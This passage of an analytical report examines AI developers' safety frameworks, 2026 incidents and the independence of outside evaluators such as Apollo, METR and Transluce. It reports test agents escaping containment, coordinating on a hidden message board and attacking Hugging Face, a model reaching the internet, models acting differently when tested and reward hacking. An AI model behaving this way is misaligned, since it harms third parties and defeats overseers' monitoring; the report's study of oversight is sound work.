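Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His insider account describes the pressure that the conflict-of-interest argument predicts at a threshold, but he was also defending an unpopular change to the policy, so he had a reason to stress the old version's faults.

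If Karnofsky is right, dropping a commitment can make a developer more honest about its test results, because it is much easier to admit that a model has crossed a line when the developer no longer has to stop work. In November 2026, under its looser policy, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for faster research, which is consistent with this. But an honest result does less good if the developer doesn't have to act on it. The pressure arose because the same company made the judgement and bore the consequences, so Anthropic could also have reduced it by letting someone else judge.

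In July 2024, 19 months before this happened, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, as Gallagher recounts. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but this one could hardly fail because it gave no date and didn't define "inconvenient".

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

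In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists the warnings the company had missed. Agents working on supposedly separate tasks had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

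About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

The tests drew out more ability than anyone wanted, so they weren't weak in the usual sense. The failure was in containing and supervising the tests. Developer control matters here because the company that wanted the results also decided whether it was safe to keep collecting them. An outside supervisor might have misread the same signs, but wouldn't have had a launch schedule to protect.

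OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned training run. The company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and to evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and estimated that this would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That computing demand may help to explain why the earlier monitoring had gaps, though OpenAI's explanation was that it had focused on the work it considered riskiest.

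The Astra decision came in the same weeks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI said its early test results were too strong to rule out that level, and it later applied the label. OpenAI treated an unclear result strictly, which is the opposite of what a company trying to stay below a threshold would do.

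OpenAI was less strict about the consequences. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further, and OpenAI had meant to add suitable safeguards to the framework before any model reached that level but hadn't done so. It devised controls for Astra as it went, allowed some of the training to continue under them, restarted its largest run on 28 August and launched the model in September. Although OpenAI could fairly answer that the new controls served the same purpose as the missing rules, it wrote them for a model it had already built and expected to launch.

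A second halt followed within weeks, after a model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the internet on 20 September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If the halt delayed a launch by as long, it would have cost the hypothetical developer in the first section about $180 million.

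OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The model hadn't reliably kept to its assigned tasks in internal tests. This safety finding delayed a release, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because business customers would hesitate to buy an agent that strays from its tasks.

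After reporting its own models' break-ins, Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic described this delay as independent of any safety incident.

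Halting a test prevents further accidents, but it also means nobody is measuring the model in the meantime. It counts as caution only if the developer also holds back the model or runs the test later in a safer environment.

### Before or after exposure

A developer's restraint is better evidence of its own incentives when no outsider has already exposed the problem. OpenAI's pauses in August came after Hugging Face had exposed the attack. Anthropic's disclosure is an intermediate case because it came after OpenAI's, according to Axios, but nobody had publicly accused Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

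OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra 17 days after it admitted its part in the attack. But Astra played no role in that attack, and outsiders couldn't have exposed the capabilities of a model they didn't have. The September alert and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra also came from OpenAI's own monitoring and tests.

Lapses also differ in who brings them to light. Anthropic itself announced the end of its pause pledge, but it was outside readers of a safety report who questioned the missing safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards linked to the model's rating, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

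OpenAI's most expensive known acts of restraint all came after July. Under the honesty condition, we would expect this even from a company that cares only about money, because outside attention raises the chance of exposure. But OpenAI had also just learned that its containment didn't work, which would have led a company that cared only about safety to pause. We therefore can't tell from the timing which motive was at work. OpenAI's choice in a similar situation would be better evidence if outside attention had moved elsewhere by then.

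Some evidence suggests that developers showed restraint before July. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. The models and the reasons for the delays are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays were long or the risks serious.

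### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models without proper oversight while knowing they were dangerous, broke its internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has obstructed his investigation. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

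No court has tested these allegations, and the state makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but may not know firsthand. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The company also pointed to its published technical report and the outside inquiry it had commissioned.

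Bonta is an elected official who may gain from taking on an unpopular company. But the state's finances depend heavily on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

The suit matters to the argument about incentives mainly because of the evidence it could make public. The figure of 80 means little without the number of tests, their severity and how OpenAI responded to each. Internal messages from late June and early July might show whether anyone mentioned a deadline when the company decided to continue. The public learned only through legal settlements that rating agencies had held back downgrades for business reasons.

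### Rules that slipped in other hands

Public authorities miss deadlines too. The European Union's AI Act requires testing and documentation, among other duties, for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The European Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies would need weren't ready.

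The legislators' 16-month postponement is longer than any developer's delay in the table, so a delay just before a deadline doesn't prove that the party with a commercial stake controls the rule. The comparison is imperfect because companies had lobbied for more time and the postponed duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, not the testing of the most capable models. The process also differed, since legislators debated the change in public and voted on it, whereas xAI could replace a numerical limit without explaining why.

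Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes, but this hasn't yet made their revisions much clearer. Zhu found that developers did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law had no effect.

The law also lets the developer write the text that the law enforces. Anthropic published a separate document for legal purposes, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's older framework commits the company to work with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that it "may" seek their input. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according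 to Gallagher, and the hypothetical developer loses that much in about an hour and a half of delay.

Tests that developers don't control have also weakened. METR, which had no product to launch, couldn't get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests reveal less partly because models are improving faster than anyone can write harder tasks. Researchers studying whether developer control predicts weaker tests would have to account for that effect before blaming developers for the rest of the decline.

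### Competition, knowledge and selection

Developers often blame competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't keep promises alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The new rules support his explanation. Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends on having a lead, and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

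Competition is one reason a bad result does a developer so much harm, so it isn't really a separate explanation from the conflict of interest, but it does change the remedy. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. Such standards would make an honest bad result less damaging, but a developer that judged its own compliance would still gain from passing. An independent evaluator could accurately report that a model had crossed a threshold, but the company could then relax that threshold because a rival had ignored it.

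A more serious rival explanation is that developers revised their frameworks because they had learned more. They wrote the first frameworks in 2023, before anyone had much experience with the models they described, so some of the early rules were probably wrong. If learning drove the revisions, they should tighten some rules and become more precise, and some did. Google DeepMind's most recent revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened, and so did Meta's, which also added 57 new ones.

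Other changes are harder to explain as learning. Google DeepMind once gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 the company removed the number and the dates, leaving a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", and described its definitions as sharper. Knowing more about the risk could justify changing the multiple to 1.5 or 3. It's less clear how it could justify having no number, unless the company had concluded that nobody could measure the rate, which would be worth telling readers.

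The impression that developers always give way comes partly from how critics select cases. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so it has nothing to report when a company keeps a promise on schedule. Zhu's fuller list reduces this bias somewhat, and weakening is still more common among the existing commitments in it. But the list covers the wording of rules, not whether developers followed them, so it doesn't show how often a team ran a required test properly and delayed a launch because of it.

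Kolter's testimony suggests that such delays happen without anyone announcing them. Weak tests can also go unannounced, and a developer has more reason to keep quiet about them than about delays. Counting both would require comparing the companies' internal records of planned launch dates, required tests and completed tests with the dates when managers approved each release.

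## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

An outside evaluator could look for the weak tests that a developer keeps quiet about, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation to do so. It can depend on the developer in four ways:

- Money: the developer pays the evaluator a fee or covers costs such as computing time.
- Access: the developer decides which models, records and employees the evaluator sees.
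- Permission to publish: the developer can remove material from the evaluator's report or stop the report from coming out.
- Future work or jobs: the evaluator wants another invitation, or its staff would like to work for the developer one day.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still needs the developer for access, and often for permission to publish and for its next project. Suppose donors give a nonprofit $2 million a year to study one developer's unreleased models. A harsh report would lower the chance that the developer invites it back next year from 90% to 60%, which costs the nonprofit $600,000 on average:

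$$(0.9 - 0.6) \times \$2\text{ million} = \$0.6\text{ million}$$

Suppose also that the nonprofit would lose $10 million in future donations if someone caught it softening a report. Under the honesty condition described earlier, it is then better off financially writing a harsh report only if the chance of exposure is above 6%, even though the developer has paid it nothing. Confidentiality lowers that chance because few people can compare the report with the evidence behind it.

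### How evaluators are funded

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. The payment can be a fee or a subsidy for using OpenAI's models, and the company says it never depends on the result. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the reason to lie, but assessors can still hope for a second contract.

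Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, isn't accepting payment for a project at OpenAI that starts in December 2026. OpenAI will still cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Covering the computing costs could let OpenAI influence how many experiments Transluce runs, and elicitation depends heavily on that number.

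Other evaluators have several kinds of income. By 2024, Apollo Research had a contract to develop tests of deception for the British government's AI institute. It had also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service for weaknesses before OpenAI launched the service, which lets customers train a model further.

A developer may also want to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners don't depend on a sale, though a possible sale would give them a far larger financial stake than any fee for testing.

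### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations on 16 November 2026:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
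- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.
- Goodfire will use its own software to analyse models from the inside during training and help OpenAI to correct problems.

California sued OpenAI on the same day, but Transluce's announcement is dated three days earlier, so the agreements weren't a response to the lawsuit. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, which goes further than what OpenAI said.

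Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reports, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps a developer fix its models isn't well placed to tell the public how well the fixes worked.

METR's terms were the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it intended to conduct the assessment, and that METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run and agreed limits on access, resources and safety. METR would be able to sample earlier versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and records of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already flagged.

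Apollo and Transluce have each described their terms in public, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some details of Apollo's from a TechCrunch report:

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, including unfinished versions from training | A handful, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
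| Limits on access | Agreed claims, models and periods | Agreed models and selected evaluations; OpenAI rules on requests for more |
| Contact with employees | People whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
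| Findings it can't publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Right to explain the limits | Apollo can explain how redactions and missing evidence affect its conclusions | Transluce can list its refused requests and say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Both evaluators can read the models' written reasoning, which outsiders rarely see in full. Apollo will also get relevant training code and data, and the rewards a model received during reinforcement learning. This will let it examine why a model behaves as it does, whereas outsiders with only the finished model can just observe its behaviour.

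OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, which carries a Reuters report, says AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. That fear is legitimate, and METR had spent much of the autumn studying internal data at Anthropic. But a developer could also use its veto to keep out a critic, and readers of the final report would have no way to tell.

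If Transluce objects to a decision about access or redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had delayed model releases, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure.

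### What Apollo has to assess

OpenAI stated Apollo's task as four reassuring claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that someone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Stating them as claims is useful because a clear counterexample would refute some of them. For instance, one confirmed attempt by a model to disable its own monitoring at OpenAI would disprove the claim about internal use. Finding no counterexample is much less informative, since Apollo will see only selected models and periods. If subversion occurred in 2 of 100 equal batches of records and Apollo examined 20 chosen at random, it would miss both about 64% of the time. It would miss both more often if someone at OpenAI chose the batches and avoided the troublesome ones.

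The claim that strong tests don't provoke subversion also depends on how hard Apollo tries to provoke it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI showed that models change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. A test that finds no subversion could therefore mean that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

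### Sam Altman's promise

Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access its employees have, after Anthropic had made the same pledge. Transluce says its access in the pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's November announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and he sees this as a possible retreat from the pledge.

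Within days, OpenAI had begun to define the role more narrowly. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September that the company had named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often give companies time in the same way, because a published flaw can help attackers until it is fixed. The delay is less justified when the finding is that a company's tests are weak, and it may keep the public from learning this until after a launch.

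Employee-level access matters mainly because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for. An employee can search the code, read old messages, hear a colleague complain and follow the lead. With similar access at Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration might have found the simulator result that some of the company's representatives knew about but didn't pass on. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees who aren't on the approved list may contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must then inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who feared for their job would presumably stay silent.

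Training records matter too. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, says a developer might train a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Evaluators could detect this from the training data, but not from the score alone. Apollo wants evaluators to have all the useful data, logs and documents that an employee would have, so that they could still reach a sound conclusion if a developer tried to hide something.

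METR proposed in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal. The magazine argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI set the limits or offer each assessor different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions comes mostly from the assessors and OpenAI.

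Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made a similar criticism after leaving the company. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, he wrote that the programme contradicts Altman's pledge and treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

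OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request a formal statement from OpenAI about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, added that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

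This is a reasonable defence of starting small. No developer had much practice at hosting outsiders, and somebody who moves between competing laboratories poses a risk that an ordinary employee doesn't. But those difficulties already existed in September, when Altman, at least as reported, made the promise without mentioning a smaller first phase. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but he says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access. If the evaluators can still see much less than an employee can, the defence will be much weaker.

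### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's older contracts gave it almost complete control over publication. Excerpts that the company released in 2025 show that an evaluator had to submit any publication for written approval. Everything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model was OpenAI's confidential information until OpenAI released the model, so an evaluator that concluded a model was too dangerous to release might never have been free to describe what it found. The contract's terms were also confidential.

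OpenAI said it reviewed publications only for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can improve a report, because outsiders can misread unfamiliar data. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's right of refusal to those grounds, so evaluators had to rely on its good faith.

The restrictions were still tight in the summer of 2026. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer but published only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but neither evaluator has verified this.

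The November terms are better in this respect. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. Transluce will publish the terms it worked under, following AEF-1, a standard for reporting such conditions. If a report leaves something out, readers should at least learn about the omission and how much it matters.

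Readers of an outside evaluation may not learn everything the evaluator was told. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a safety check for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs itself or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since the engineer might be wrong, but it may also leave Apollo unable to disclose something it is sure of.

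Transluce's restriction on internal models has a wider effect because it applies where independent evidence would be most valuable. Outsiders know least about internal models, and some evaluators now consider internal use a more important danger than release. If OpenAI's evaluations missed 5% of the deception in its released models and 40% in an internal one, the public report could include the 5% but not the 40%. Transluce will give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, so a bad result could still affect OpenAI's decisions, but the public would have to trust the committee to act on it.

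OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't redact a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. The promise is useful but hard to enforce. The evidence for an unfavourable finding will often contain confidential details, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic, so a developer can usually give an acceptable reason for a deletion. Apollo could object publicly if it thought the reason was false, but it would then be in a dispute with the organisation that decides whether to invite it back.

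### The next invitation

Apollo has worked with OpenAI repeatedly. It tested the model o1 before its release in 2024, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026. The two organisations also developed tests together for "scheming", in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal, and stress-tested an early method for reducing it, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

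This experience makes Apollo well qualified for the job, but it also means that Apollo may judge tests or training methods it helped create or study, and people tend to be less critical of their own work. Accounting firms have the same problem when they audit systems they advised a client to adopt. Apollo could reduce the problem by disclosing which parts of OpenAI's approach it contributed to, or by leaving those parts to METR or Transluce.

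Transluce is a clear example of an evaluator under pressure to protect future work. Its six weeks should end around mid-January, and the larger assessment is due in early 2027, but its details are not settled. Transluce may therefore be writing a report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over its next project. It has no fee to protect, but it wants broader access, which matters more to a research group than a fee would.

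The evaluators have some bargaining power too, however. OpenAI wants credible assessors, and having one quit in protest would be especially damaging after the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit. Transluce has announced that it will list the requests OpenAI refused, which discourages refusals. Publicly naming the assessors in advance also helps prevent rating shopping, in which a developer could quietly hire four evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. Readers now know to expect two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, and would notice if any failed to appear.

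An evaluator may also have commercial reasons to warn about AI risks. Apollo Research promotes a monitoring tool called Watcher alongside its announcement, and worry about misbehaving models presumably attracts users to such a tool. Together with the wish to please OpenAI, this incentive could make Apollo's reports harsher on some subjects and gentler on others.

Conflicts of interest involving jobs are harder to trace. The field is small, so a researcher who assesses one of the leading developers has probably thought about working there or has friends who work there. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period before an assessor could join OpenAI would protect readers of the report, while one before joining a competitor would mostly protect OpenAI's secrets.

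### Anthropic's own arrangements

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research began before either pledge. That study lasted nearly twice as long as Transluce's pilot will. TecnoAndroid therefore gives Anthropic too little credit when it describes OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on the idea.

The study covered a single question, so it was narrower than a standing programme with employee-level access. But METR said that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration. An evaluator that mainly wanted to be invited back would probably have said this more softly. NPR connects the report with new calls for regulation.

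### Whether evaluators restrain developers

Many people suspect that outside evaluators lend developers credibility without restraining them. Mother Jones makes a version of this argument when it objects to OpenAI and the assessors describing their work as collaboration. OpenAI openly acknowledges wanting credibility in its 2025 account of outside testing, which lists building trust as one of the purposes. But a developer that wants credibility can still learn from the testing, so the suspicion should be checked against cases in which evaluators found something unwelcome.

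Evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. When OpenAI released o1, Apollo published its own paper with more results and fuller explanations than OpenAI's system card, and newspapers covered it widely. More recent joint research found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever their grader seems to want over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This is unflattering because companies buy these models to follow instructions. These cases are weaker evidence than they look if Leicht is right that developers can benefit from frightening results. METR's complaints about the survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports are harder to explain as publicity, because a miscounted survey doesn't make a model more attractive to buyers.

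Outside evaluators have also changed how a developer tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see whether an attacker could make it highly dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders could afford to repeat this test, so OpenAI shared its method and results with outside evaluators over several weeks and asked for criticism. It changed the final procedure in response, and recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

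The account comes from OpenAI, which chose to report a case that ended well. But critics can check the list of rejected suggestions that the company published, and a developer that wanted only an endorsement could have asked for one after the work was finished. The reviewers influenced the method, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they changed its decision to release the model.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how an investigation can fall short without anyone suppressing it. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan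 Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

Six days for three people comes to 18 working days at most on site. Apollo's six assessors will have about 500 if they work full time for four months:

$$6 \text{ people} \times 4 \text{ months} \times 21 \text{ days} = 504$$

More time would have helped the inquiry, and so would better ways of understanding hundreds of agents working together. Greenblatt said nobody had these. A fully independent evaluator would have faced the same obstacle. OpenAI announced that it was pausing some training before the inquiry published its findings, so it is hard to say how much the outsiders contributed to that decision.

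Days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own research threshold. This is the best candidate for a case of a developer giving way to an outside finding. Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on the statement even without METR's report, and the company had known what METR was finding before the public did. Still, Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep telling investors that it had not yet met the threshold while METR's figures were in the news.

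None of these cases shows an outside evaluator stopping or delaying a release. That is some evidence that it hasn't happened, because an evaluator that had done so would have a strong reason to mention it. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because OpenAI's own safety committee had delayed models without anyone announcing it, and an evaluator bound by OpenAI's older contract terms would have needed the company's written permission to say it had stopped or delayed a release.

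## Arrangements that separate the evaluator from the developer

Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but still depends on the company for access and permission to publish. Payment is therefore only one of five questions about an evaluator's independence:

1. Who selects the evaluator? A developer that selects can pick a lenient one.
2. Who pays? Whoever pays can stop paying, or offer more work.
3. Who grants access? An evaluator can't report on records it never saw.
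4. Who controls publication? A harsh finding that stays private puts little pressure on anyone.
5. Who checks the evaluator? Without repeat tests or inspections, nobody learns which evaluators are careless.

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the answers to these questions are someone other than the developer. The table gives the answers for seven arrangements that reformers have proposed or governments have tried.

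| Arrangement | Selects | Pays | Grants access | Controls publication | Checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and minimum conditions | Developer | Developer or donors | Developer | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions | Readers |
| Income limits and cooling-off periods | Developer | Several clients | Developer | As the contract says | Nobody in particular |
| Assignment from a pool | Public board | Developer | Developer, unless a law compels it | As the board's rules say | The board |
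| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developer, unless a law compels it | As the fund's rules say | The fund or a separate body |
| Government testing | The state | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a law compels it | The state | Legislators and courts |
| Licensed verification organisations | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, under the licensing rules | As the law says | The licensing agency |
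| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Developer, as a condition of cover | Insurer, which may publish nothing | The insurer's own losses |

The developer's control over access is the hardest to remove. Changing who pays an evaluator doesn't give it access to the developer's models, so most of these arrangements also need a law or contract covering access.

### Publishing the terms

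The lightest reform leaves the developer in charge and has evaluators publish the conditions they worked under. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, released its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard prohibits the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. It comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete.

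The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluators. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own highly privileged staff and to communicate directly with the company's board. It would allow only time-limited redactions to protect things like security and customers' data. It would also bar developers from owning or governing the evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making any payment depend on its findings. The letter still assumes that companies choose their evaluators. It calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report, but doesn't specify who would provide it.

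Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1. The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment.

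Another gap is that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American cardiology societies have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

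A few extra questions would close most of these gaps, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers them already. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job talks, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, though, and that problem is harder to solve. A reader who learns that an evaluator hopes to be invited back still can't tell whether that hope changed the report.

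Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to label the strength of the evidence. They recommend Level 1, which matches the best current work by outside assessors, as a baseline for all advanced developers. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the whole company. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at Levels 3 and 4.

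These levels would stop a company from presenting a ten-day test as a full audit. But they measure only how much the auditor saw, so a developer could still buy a high-level audit from a firm it chose for its friendliness. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard contract terms that prevent shopping for auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

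### Limits on income and job moves

Accountants worry about firms that depend on one client. Their international ethics code treats it as a threat to independence if a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An evaluator would struggle to meet that limit because so few companies build the most capable models. If it earned equal amounts from four developers and nothing from anyone else, each would supply 25%. To bring each down to 15%, it would need other income:

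$$100\% - 4 \times 15\% = 40\%$$

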